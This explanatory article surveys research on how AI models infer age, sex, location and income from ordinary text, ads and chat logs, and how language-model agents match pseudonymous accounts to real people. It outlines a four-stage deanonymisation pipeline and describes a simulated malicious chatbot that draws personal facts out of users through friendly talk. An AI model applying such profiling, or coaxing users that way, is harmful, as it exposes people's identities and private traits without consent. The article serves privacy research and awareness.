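# How AI models infer private facts from data thought to be harmless

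## How private facts can be read from unrelated data

AI models can infer private facts about people from data that never states those facts, such as a list of hobbies, a photograph, a medical image or a few sentences about a commute. The people who shared the data usually thought it was harmless. This kind of inference was possible before today's models. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied what Facebook users had marked with the Like button, and found that liking a page called "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. The researchers could see no obvious connection between the two, but a program could still use the correlation to predict intelligence.

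Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person that the data does not state, such as age or health. Re-identification, also called deanonymisation, means finding which real person an unnamed record, account or text belongs to. In practice, one often leads to the other. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name masked and calls it a first paper. Another of the student's posts praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city, which has only one university. An attacker can infer the student's university and first authorship from these posts, then find the name in the conference's public list of accepted papers if only one paper fits.

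Memorisation is a separate problem, in which a model stores details from its training data and repeats them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) points out that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, while inference works on any text given to the model. Deleting a person's data from the training set therefore gives no protection against inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from the past decade and found that 48.4% covered leakage of training data and only 5.8% covered attribute inference.

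### Identifiers, and what the attacker already knows

The traditional way to make data safe is to delete direct identifiers, which are details that uniquely mark a person, such as a name, phone number or record number. This can leave quasi-identifiers, which many people share but which help to single someone out in combination. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) showed that people can still be identified after this deletion. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Hospital datasets at the time often left out names but kept those last three fields alongside diagnoses. Anyone with both files could match them on the shared fields to link names to diagnoses.

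The voter list is an example of auxiliary information, which is anything an attacker knows from outside the released data. The publisher of the hospital records does not control this information and usually cannot list what an attacker might know.

A detail dismissed as noise because it doesn't serve a system's purpose can still correlate with something private. In the mid-1990s, a British company tracked prescriptions for drug firms and replaced doctors' names with letters. In the textbook chapter *Inference Control*, Ross Anderson describes evaluating the system and realising that an alert sales representative could still identify doctors. Doctor B's prescriptions fell sharply in one week of January, which a sales analyst would average out as an irregularity, but the representative would know which local doctor had gone skiing that week. The company had to switch from counts to percentages,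 drop some doctors at random and shift the figures by a few weeks.

### Adding up cues in bits

Most cues are much weaker than a birth date, but they add up quickly. In information theory, learning a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population gives −log₂ *p* bits of information, and each bit halves the pool of candidates. A fact true of half the population gives 1 bit, and one true of an eighth gives 3.

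A city of a million people needs about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Suppose someone's posts give away the following:

- sex, worth 1 bit
- an age band that covers one resident in 16, worth 4 bits
- a job that one resident in a thousand holds, worth about 10 bits
- one neighbourhood out of 32 of equal size, worth 5 bits

These four facts, which most people would tell a stranger, add up to 20 bits. That corresponds to 2 × 16 × 1,000 × 32 = 1,024,000 combinations, slightly more than the number of residents in the city.

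With twenty bits, however, about one other resident on average will still fit the description by chance, and the probability that nobody else does is only about 38%. Adding five more bits, such as a hobby that one person in 32 pursues, raises that probability to about 97%.

All of this assumes that the cues are independent, which they seldom are. In an example from a primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, learning that a stranger is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits of information. Someone who already knows the birthday learns nothing new, and someone who knows only that the birth month is December gains 1.63 bits. The calculation should therefore use each new fact's probability given everything already known. In the city example, suppose the job is at a hospital and a quarter of the people who hold that job live in the surrounding neighbourhood. The neighbourhood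 then adds 2 bits instead of 5, the total drops to 17, and about eight people fit the description.

Correlated facts reveal less together, on average, than the sum of what each reveals alone, but for unusual people they reveal more. Sweeney found a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community, where fewer than twelve residents were under 65. For a young person living there, age and address together reveal far more than the sum of what each reveals separately.

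An average can hide how much a dataset reveals about an unusual person. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis* gives the example of a group of 100 in which 99 people belong to one category and one person to the other. Revealing everyone's category releases only 0.08 bits per person on average, yet it completely identifies the one person who differs. The popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth has a related problem. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, note that it treats all combinations of facts as equally common. In their model, an attacker with 40 bits on average would correctly identify 99% of the world's population under one distribution of the facts and 45% under another. Adding up bits is therefore useful for showing that a few cues may be enough to identify someone, but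 it is a poor way to certify that a dataset is safe.

Some kinds of data contain more than enough information to identify a person. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) used three months of location records to estimate that four known points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

### From census tables to Facebook likes

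In the best-known estimate in this field, Sweeney calculated that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people) were probably unique by ZIP code, birth date and sex. The figure fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Sweeney worked from summary tables of the 1990 census rather than matching individuals. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census and got 63% for ZIP code, birth date and sex. Both estimates are plausible given a calculation by Cook in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*. Cook finds that the three facts together provide 29.7 bits of identifying information, and singling out one person in the US population takes roughly 28. That margin should be enough to identify most people but not everyone.

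Sweeney's join depends on two files that share a few columns, such as postcode and birth date. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The data had no names, postcodes or birth dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber's viewing to find that subscriber's record. Their algorithm compares the few films the attacker knows about with every record and gives more weight to films that few people rated. It declares a match only if the best candidate scores much higher than the second best.

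Finding one person's record among 480,189 sets of film ratings takes about 19 bits of information. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two of the eight ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days. This works because each person has rated a tiny fraction of all films, and hardly any two people have rated the same ones.

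Those percentages come from simulations in which the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the dataset itself. In a much smaller test with real outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the records with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users, keeping the number low to respect the site's terms. They found two matches. Both were extremely strong, but they were too few to show what share of subscribers an attacker could have named, and the researchers called the result a proof of concept. The more lasting lesson is that a publisher cannot make a fixed list of quasi-identifiers for such data, because any film an attacker knows a subscriber has rated becomes one.

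Sweeney's and Netflix's cases both involve looking a person up in a table, whereas Kosinski and colleagues predicted facts that the Likes did not contain. Their 58,466 US volunteers shared their Likes and profile details, and some also answered surveys and took psychological tests. The researchers compressed a grid of users and 55,814 Likes into at most 100 underlying dimensions, then fitted ordinary regression models to predict each trait from those dimensions. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the predictions relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears", each only moderately informative. For some traits, even a single random Like gave better than chance results, and accuracy rose with more Likes, though by less each time.

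### How to score a guess

Kosinski and colleagues reported that their model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases. Far fewer than 88% of the men it would label gay are actually gay.

The 88% is an AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a classifier gives two ill people scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The ill person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the illness is.

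Two other measures, precision and recall, apply once someone acts on the scores. Precision is the share of an attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of all findable targets that the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who could find 40 people, names 10 and gets 8 right has a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%.

Now take 10,000 men like those in the Facebook sample, where 4.3% of the men had profiles that listed an interest only in men. That makes 430 gay men and 9,570 others. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows the following two cut-offs, among many:

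| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men flagged, of 430 | 344 | 109 |
| Other men flagged, of 9,570 | 1,914 | 96 |
| Precision | 15% | 53% |
| Recall | 80% | 25% |

The lenient cut-off classifies about 80% of the men in each group correctly, yet 85% of the men it flags are not gay, because there are so many more straight men to misclassify. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the same cut-off would have a precision of 80%. The strict cut-off has higher precision but misses three in four gay men. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, since a classifier that flagged nobody would be right about 95.7% of the men.

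Re-identification has the same difficulty. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that if few of the people an attacker looks up have a match among the candidates, most guesses will be false, so a careful attacker abstains when unsure. Poor precision gives people only limited protection, however, because an incorrect prediction could also endanger someone's freedom or even life, as Kosinski and colleagues warn.

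### What general-purpose models changed

Each of the older methods required something hard to get. Sweeney needed structured tables, as did Narayanan and Shmatikov. Kosinski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of volunteers whose traits they already knew, and a separate trained model for each trait. Earlier work on guessing an author's traits from text also needed labelled examples, and mostly covered age and gender because examples for other traits were scarce.

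With a general-purpose language model, an attacker doesn't need to build a table or train a classifier. The attacker pastes in ordinary text and asks a question, and the model draws on what it learned about the world in general training. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles themselves. In 2023 they estimated that the models they tested did such work 240 times as fast and at a hundredth of the cost.

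The lower cost may be the larger part of the change. Lermen and colleagues used language models to link pseudonymous accounts to real people for $1 to $4 a profile, and they argue that the models pick up the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise. Most people used to be safe because few were worth a day of an investigator's time. Chen and colleagues gave an automated agent little more than a person's full name and affiliation. The agent assembled personal profiles from public sources with over 90% factual accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each. The targets were not anonymous, so the result measures the cost of collecting and interpreting public information rather than the cost of re-identification.

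## Guessing age, income and home town from ordinary writing

Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Reddit user's comment about a bad intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The comment doesn't mention a city, but GPT-4 answered Melbourne and cited the hook turn as its reason. In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right first pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change, which keeps the tram tracks clear. Melbourne is the city best known for it. Roughly one person in 1,500 worldwide lives there, so the phrase "hook turn" can provide ten or eleven bits of information about the writer's identity.

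### The Reddit study

Staab and colleagues made up that example, like all the examples they published, to avoid exposing real users. Their main experiment used 5,814 real comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, posted between 2012 and early 2016. They drew the profiles from 381 forums where people tend to reveal personal details, such as those for particular cities, professions or parents.

Two of the researchers labelled the profiles for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Both labelled about a quarter of the data, where they agreed on 90% of the labels that both were confident about. They rated how certain they were of each label. They also rated how hard it was to infer, from 1 if the user had stated the fact outright to 5 if it took considerable effort even with a search engine. Unlike the models, they could see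 which forum each comment came from.

Each model was then given a profile's comments and told to play a guessing game, reasoning step by step and making three guesses per attribute, best first. Top-1 accuracy is the share of labels that the first guess matches, and top-3 accuracy counts a match with any of the three. A guess at a specific age counted as right if it was within five years of the label. The researchers scored only the 1,066 labels they had been at least "quite certain" of.

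GPT-4 did best of the nine models, with a top-1 accuracy of 85.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 95.2%. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reached 66% in its largest version and 51% in its smallest. The GPT-4 run, on which the researchers based their 240-fold speed estimate, took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. GPT-4's top-1 accuracy varied a good deal by attribute:

| Attribute | GPT-4, first guess right |
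|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Memorisation does not explain these scores. The researchers gave most of the models the first part of 720 of the longer comments and asked them to complete the rest. The models reproduced little beyond well-known jokes and web addresses.

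The bigger problem is that accuracy is measured against a human reader's inferences from the comments, not against ages and incomes reported by the Reddit users themselves. A score of 85.5% therefore means that GPT-4 usually agreed with that reader. The researchers labelled 1,184 of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 profiles), or 28%, so the accuracy figure covers only facts that a person could already infer.

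Many of those were also easy. Users had stated 311 of the 1,184 facts outright, so these required no inference, and another 561 took only a simple step, such as concluding that someone who mentions "my wife" is married. GPT-4 was still fairly accurate on harder cases. For the five attributes on which the researchers later tested redaction, its accuracy was 85% at the easiest level and 69% at the hardest, but the hardest level had only 13 labels.

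### SynthPAI and later models

The researchers kept the Reddit dataset private, so other groups could not run new models on it. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 fictional profiles, and language-model agents, each playing one profile, talked to each other in 103 Reddit-style threads. The agents were instructed to reflect their profiles strongly without stating the facts in them. This produced 7,823 comments, with 1,110 human-checked labels that matched the underlying profiles. People did barely better than chance at telling the comments from real ones.

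Open models, which anyone can download and run privately, soon came close to the 2023 scores. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) tests a defence on SynthPAI. Without the defence, accuracy was 83.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 82.0% for Qwen2.5, and the average over eight models was 74.9%.

SynthPAI differs from Reddit in ways that make a direct comparison risky. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that SynthPAI's users post less than real users and write much shorter comments, which makes them harder to profile. But they also write under instructions to reflect their demographic profile, which real people don't, so they may be easier to profile in some respects.

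Published tests also lag behind the models in use. *GraphProfiler* (September 2026) ran all its reported profiling experiments on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The published numbers are therefore better read as the minimum an attacker can do now.

An attacker may be able to infer an author's age without seeing the text. Some models keep a running internal summary of what they have read, called a recurrent state. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) trained a predictor on a sample of under 0.2% of that state, taken from a Qwen model as it processed SynthPAI comments. The predictor guessed age to within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for guessing the median age every time.

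### Content, dialect and stereotype

Models draw on at least three sources of signal when they profile a writer, and these fail in different ways.

Some facts follow from what the text says. Staab and colleagues give the example of a commenter who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade. First-graders are about six, so the commenter was born around 1963. Another commenter had to do "RS" in Switzerland before starting university. RS stands for recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so this commenter is almost certainly male. Inferences like these work for unusual people as well as typical ones.

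Dialect and style can reveal facts about a writer whatever the topic. One comment in the same set, about giving up seats, uses "kaypoh", a Singaporean word for a busybody, and ends its sentences with "la" and "leh". A reader who knows Singaporean English can infer where the writer is from even if the comment mentions no landmark.

The remaining source is either the base rate, meaning how common a trait is among people who write about a given topic, or a stereotype. Staab and colleagues simulated a malicious chatbot that tried to learn its users' location, age and sex through friendly conversation. When one simulated user mentioned clearing snow from the driveway, the chatbot noted that men usually do this in several cultures. The user's profile was male, but clearing snow didn't prove it. Over 224 such conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time, although the simulated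 users had instructions not to reveal these facts.

A separate experiment removed the writing to test how well GPT-4 could guess from base rates alone. The researchers gave it rows of census data about foreign-born New Yorkers and asked it, for example, to guess a person's sex from job, income, age, birthplace, neighbourhood and working hours. On all five attributes tested, GPT-4 did better than always guessing the most common answer. On sex, income and place of birth, it nearly matched classifiers the researchers had trained on about 100,000 rows.

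Better models should gain the most from clues in content and dialect, because each additional obscure fact a model knows lets it infer something from more comments. Guesses that rely on base rates have a maximum accuracy. If 80% of the people who ask a certain question about Linux are men, a model that sees only the question can guess their sex correctly at most 80% of the time.

### ChatGPT histories with known answers

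Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had true answers to check a model's guesses against, which the Reddit study lacked. They paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and report their age and country. The crowdwork platform supplied each person's gender. An open model, Llama 3.3, first removed every message it judged to state the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then guessed age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

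The table compares Llama 3.3 with two simpler methods. One always guesses the largest group, and the other is a conventional classifier, XGBoost, which the researchers trained on the users' vocabulary, style and topics. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size.

| | Accuracy, largest group | Accuracy, Llama 3.3 | F1, XGBoost | F1, Llama 3.3 |
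|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 66% | 76% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is strong, though some of it may come from plain giveaways, such as most Brazilians writing in Portuguese. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether place names were still in the text. Its introduction describes software that removed named entities, but its methods section describes that software as part of a separate audit that covered only English messages. Age results were weaker, with Llama 3.3 hardly improving on a classifier trained on about a thousand people. This makes GPT-4's 78% for age on Reddit look much less impressive, because that figure covered only users whose age a human reader could already estimate.

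Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: technical topics suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and contemporary interests suggest someone young. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the errors were consistent with these assumptions. The model took 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It got the country wrong for about 200 people and placed 113 of them in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

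With the first 5% of a user's history, the model guessed gender correctly for 73% of users and country for 59%. With the full history, gender accuracy rose by only three percentage points, while country accuracy rose to 81%. This is also consistent with country guesses relying largely on concrete clues that accumulate, and gender guesses relying on a general impression that forms early and changes little.

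### Does the model just guess the majority?

A high score for guessing writers' sex means little if most of them are men, because a model could do well by always answering "male". In a second test, Staab and colleagues used tweets from a competition dataset with equal numbers of men and women, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4 classified 1,715 of 1,900 writers correctly, or 90.2%, without any training on the task. The best specialised system in the original competition had scored 82.2%, on a different sample.

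The objection is stronger against a study in which people wrote nothing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ACM Web Conference 2026, used 435,314 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. The volunteers had filled in a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads between 2021 and 2023. Facebook's system chooses ads partly by predicting who will respond to them, so the ads a person sees partly reflect what the system has learned about that person. An ordinary browser extension, such as an ad blocker or coupon finder, could collect the same data.

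Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad in words, guessed the user's traits from each browsing session, and then combined its notes on all of a user's sessions into one profile. Chen and colleagues compared the results with always guessing the most common answer in the Australian population. But their volunteers were far from typical Australians, so the last column below shows the score for always guessing the most common answer among the volunteers, calculated from the paper's demographic counts.

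| Attribute (number of options) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Commonest nationally | Commonest among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Age bracket (7) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Employment (3) | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Education (3) | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Party preference (5) | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.1% |
| Income bracket (12) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% |

On party preference, the model scored only slightly higher than the 37.1% it would have got by guessing Labor for everyone. It far outscored the national baseline only because that baseline guesses the Liberal–National Coalition, which just 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred. The model wasn't just answering Labor, since its F1 score, averaged equally over the five options, was about 24%, and answering Labor every time would give about 11%. Still, the ads revealed little about most people's politics, and the model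 did worse on exact income than a constant guess would have.

The model named the right age bracket twice as often as either baseline, and its guess was less than one bracket off on average. Its income guesses were somewhat closer than the national baseline's, with an average error of 2.7 brackets against 3.1, so the ads seem to contain a faint signal about how well off someone is.

Newer models infer some of these facts better. Chen and colleagues asked six people and several models to profile users from 100 single sessions. GPT-4o got the user's sex right in 60% of them and GPT-5 in 76%, about level with the human average of 74%. For party preference, GPT-4o was right in 26%, GPT-5 in 25% and the humans in 25%. A stronger model cannot infer a fact that the ads barely reflect. With only 100 sessions, small differences mean little, and the humans saw the ad images while the models saw text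 descriptions. Profiling 100 sessions cost about 18 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with $40 for a human annotator.

### Which facts are easy

Country or region is the easiest of these facts to infer from a long stretch of writing, because vocabulary, institutions and local customs reveal it. Sex is easy to infer when people write about topics typical of their sex, and much harder otherwise. Models guessed relationship status and birthplace with over 90% accuracy on Reddit, but only where a human had found evidence for them.

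Models tend to guess age roughly right, though the chat-log results suggest that older people who use new technology are an exception. Income is consistently hard to guess, and it was the attribute GPT-4 inferred least accurately on Reddit. Counting the model's second guess raised its accuracy on income from 62.5% to 87%, which suggests that it was confusing neighbouring income brackets.

Voting preference is even harder to infer. Zaman and Garimella also collected Google and YouTube histories from 212 of their Indian participants and asked them about religion, education, income and voting. The best F1 score from any source was 0.52 for voting preference and 0.62 for income. Religion reached 0.83 from YouTube searches, many of which were for prayers and rituals. Accuracy also depended on the kind of data. Searches were better than ChatGPT histories for predicting religion and income, but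 worse for age, education and voting.

A more recent model also inferred some kinds of facts better than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred about its users. 90% of the inferences about the languages they used and 80% of those about their interests received high scores, but only 67% of those about current residence and 45% of those about family composition did.

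### What people expect a model to infer

People could partly protect themselves if they knew which remarks were revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 American adults could recognize such remarks. Each participant read four short SynthPAI comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. The researchers had chosen comments whose labels indicated that only one attribute could be inferred. Participants got credit for rating that attribute "likely" or "very likely". Random answers on the five-point scale would earn credit 40% of the time.

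On average, participants spotted 48% of the attributes. Only 8% caught all four, and 14% missed all four, about the share that random answering would produce. They did best with location, which 67% recognised, and worst with occupation, at 21%. They also raised many false alarms. For some combinations of comment and attribute, more than half expected an inference that the labels did not support.

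Participants may have seemed worse at spotting leaks than they were because some of the labels are questionable. In one comment, the writer says that after turning 30, people "respected me driving them around more", and the expected answer is that the writer drives a taxi. A participant could reasonably think this too thin to reveal an occupation. However, the setting probably raised the scores, since Wang and colleagues had told participants to look for leaks, which people rarely do while typing an ordinary message.

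Even after learning what a model could infer, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four comments they read, though the comments were fictional and not their own. People who used chatbots every day were no better at foreseeing the inferences than people who rarely used them.

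## Matching pseudonymous accounts to real people

Once a model has inferred a writer's city, job and hobbies, an attacker can look for the one person who fits all of them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, meaning a language model that runs web searches and chooses its own next steps, could do this without human help. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and deleted direct identifiers such as names, usernames and personal websites. The agent received only the summary and had to identify the user.

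The agent named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It gave no name for almost all of the others. It identified a smaller share of people in two small tests on Reddit, finding 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision and 9 of 36 people from a forum about software careers at 90% precision.

The Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people. They had all published a link to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they posted. The summaries also kept details such as universities, colleagues' names and local cafés, on the grounds that searching for one of these would not lead straight to the user. Nobody has measured the success rate for people who try to hide, because researchers cannot check a guess against a name that the user never revealed.

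### From posts to a name in four stages

An agent on the open web is hard to study, since much of its success may come from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a pipeline that looks for a target's match within a fixed pool of candidate accounts. It has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads each account's posts and condenses them into a short profile of distinctive facts, such as a town, an occupation and an unusual pet.
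2. Search: a program turns each profile into an embedding, a long row of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's.
3. Reason: a language model compares the target with the shortlisted candidates and picks the likeliest. In some experiments a stronger model then checks that pick.
4. Calibrate: the pipeline ranks its proposed matches by confidence, so that the attacker can discard any below a chosen cut-off.

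The search stage is fast but imprecise. In one Reddit experiment, it ranked the right account first for only about 60% of targets, but placed it among the closest 15 for about 80%. The reasoning stage can recover many of the matches that search ranked below first. For the last stage, the researchers either had the model rate its confidence or ran a tournament, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and picked the more plausible one.

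The Netflix attack of 2008 followed much the same outline, but it could only return the single closest record.

### Results on LinkedIn and Reddit

The researchers ran the pipeline on three matching tasks. In the first, it started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people's Hacker News accounts. In the second, it used only opinions of films to try to match what 9,781 Reddit users had written in the site's largest film forum to what they had written in five smaller ones. For the third, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into an older and a newer half, deleted a year's worth in between, and tested whether the pipeline could match the halves.

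| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, classical method | Recall at 90% precision, pipeline | Recall at 99% precision, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Between film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Older to newer comments | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the LinkedIn task, the comparison with the classical method is a little unfair, because that method was designed for film ratings and the researchers had to feed it a list of 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as skills and employers. The pipeline's own search stage is a more informative baseline. It reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision without any reasoning, and having a model read the shortlist raised recall tenfold. In the film task, both methods started from the same extracted reviews. The pipeline beat the classical method but still missed 97% of users at the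 strict cut-off.

The 45.1% figure is also less certain than it looks. It corresponds to 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones, so one or two more errors can shift the cut-off a long way. A separate analysis in the same paper gives 33.0% for the same task, precision and number of candidates. At 90% precision, the two analyses agree to within a percentage point.

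The third task had the highest recall at 90% precision, but it is the least like a real attack on someone with a secret account. It is more like linking the accounts of a person who abandons one and opens another on the same site without changing habits. The two accounts might have much less in common if the person kept one of them for a sensitive subject.

### Text, effort and the size of the pool

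Accounts are much easier to match when people write more in both places. In the film task, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of forums, 8.4% for two to four films, 23.2% for five to nine and 48.1% for ten or more. The overall result was poor because almost half of the users had only one such film. The researchers had already excluded everyone who had none, and only 241 users had ten or more.

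More computation also helps. When GPT-5.2 checked the proposed matches with high rather than low reasoning effort, recall at 99% precision rose from 1.4% to 2.8% in the film task and from 36.0% to 45.1% on LinkedIn. At 90% precision, the extra effort made no real difference on LinkedIn, so it seems to have helped mainly in distinguishing near-certain matches from good ones.

Adding candidates hurt less than one might expect. As the LinkedIn task's pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. The researchers fitted a line to their measurements, where *N* is the number of candidates:

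recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the result by about nine percentage points. Extrapolating the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but nobody has tested the pipeline on pools that large. For matching older to newer comments, a similar line gives about 35% at a million, but it is based on just three pool sizes, the largest of them 10,000. One reason the trend might not continue is that the reasoning stage can only choose from the shortlist, and the search stage that produces the shortlist deteriorates faster as the pool grows.

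### When most targets have no match

In all three tasks, every target had a match in the pool. A real attacker searching a list of employees for the owner of a pseudonymous account, for instance, usually doesn't know whether the owner is on the list.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how far precision falls as matches become rarer. Let *m* be the share of targets that have a match, *R* the recall, *W* the share of matchable targets for which the attack picks the wrong candidate, and *F* the share of unmatchable targets for which it names anyone at all. Then

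precision = *mR* / (*mR* + *mW* + (1 − *m*)*F*)

Suppose an attack has a recall of 50%, with *W* at 2% and *F* at 3%. Its results for 1,000 targets would be:

| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 96% |
| 100 | 50 | 29 | 63% |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The attacker can respond with a stricter cut-off, which lowers *F* but also recall. Lermen and colleagues ran a test with about 5,000 matchable and 5,000 unmatchable Reddit accounts. They estimated that the pipeline, without its tournament, could keep 90% precision and still find 9% of matchable users even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

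The test's 5,000 unmatchable accounts are too few to support that estimate. When matches are so rare, 90% precision requires the attack to name someone for no more than about one in a million unmatchable targets. A single false alarm among the 5,000 would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%, so the 9% must come from a cut-off at which the researchers saw none. But zero false alarms in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, which would put precision under 2%.

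Lermen and colleagues also argue that their rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts even if their recall doesn't. Even then, precision would fall if recall did, because there would be fewer right names for the same number of wrong ones. If the web agent had correctly identified half as many of the Hacker News users and made the same 25 mistakes, its precision would have been 82%.

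Some services pass people's questions on to a chatbot company without revealing who sent them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company could match these anonymous conversations to customers whose earlier conversations it already had. The test included some users with no known history, who therefore had no correct match. In WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the attack correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of users with a known history. At the same cut-off, it wrongly matched 10% of users without one. If the two groups were equally large, at least half of the users it matched would be misidentified.

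The attack worked much better on sessions with coding assistants, where it found 50–75% of users, but that test had only about 30 users with a known history. The attack compared embeddings and didn't use a model to reason over the closest matches, so a determined company could probably do better.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

One set of tests involved people who had not linked their real names to what they said. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The 125 scientists among them described a recent research project from first idea to final output, and Anthropic had redacted some details.

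Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists' interview transcripts mentioned published work. A model with web search looked for publications matching each description, which took about four minutes and cost under 50 cents per transcript. It returned seven high-confidence matches, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some of the six were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group.

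Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine names correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the scientists' public profiles. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) later confirmed six matches with a different agent, but they could not tell whether these were the same six people Li had found.

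None of these counts is fully verified. The researchers had no list of the true names and checked matches by comparing transcripts with public records, so a wrong match to a close colleague on the same project might pass the check. If all nine of Lermen and colleagues' matches are right, they identified 27% of the scientists they tried to identify and 7% of the 125.

Even a few correct matches could do harm. As Li points out, some participants criticised colleagues, admitted to doubts about their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". More participants may also become identifiable over time. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review,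 and its publication would give an attacker the missing auxiliary information.

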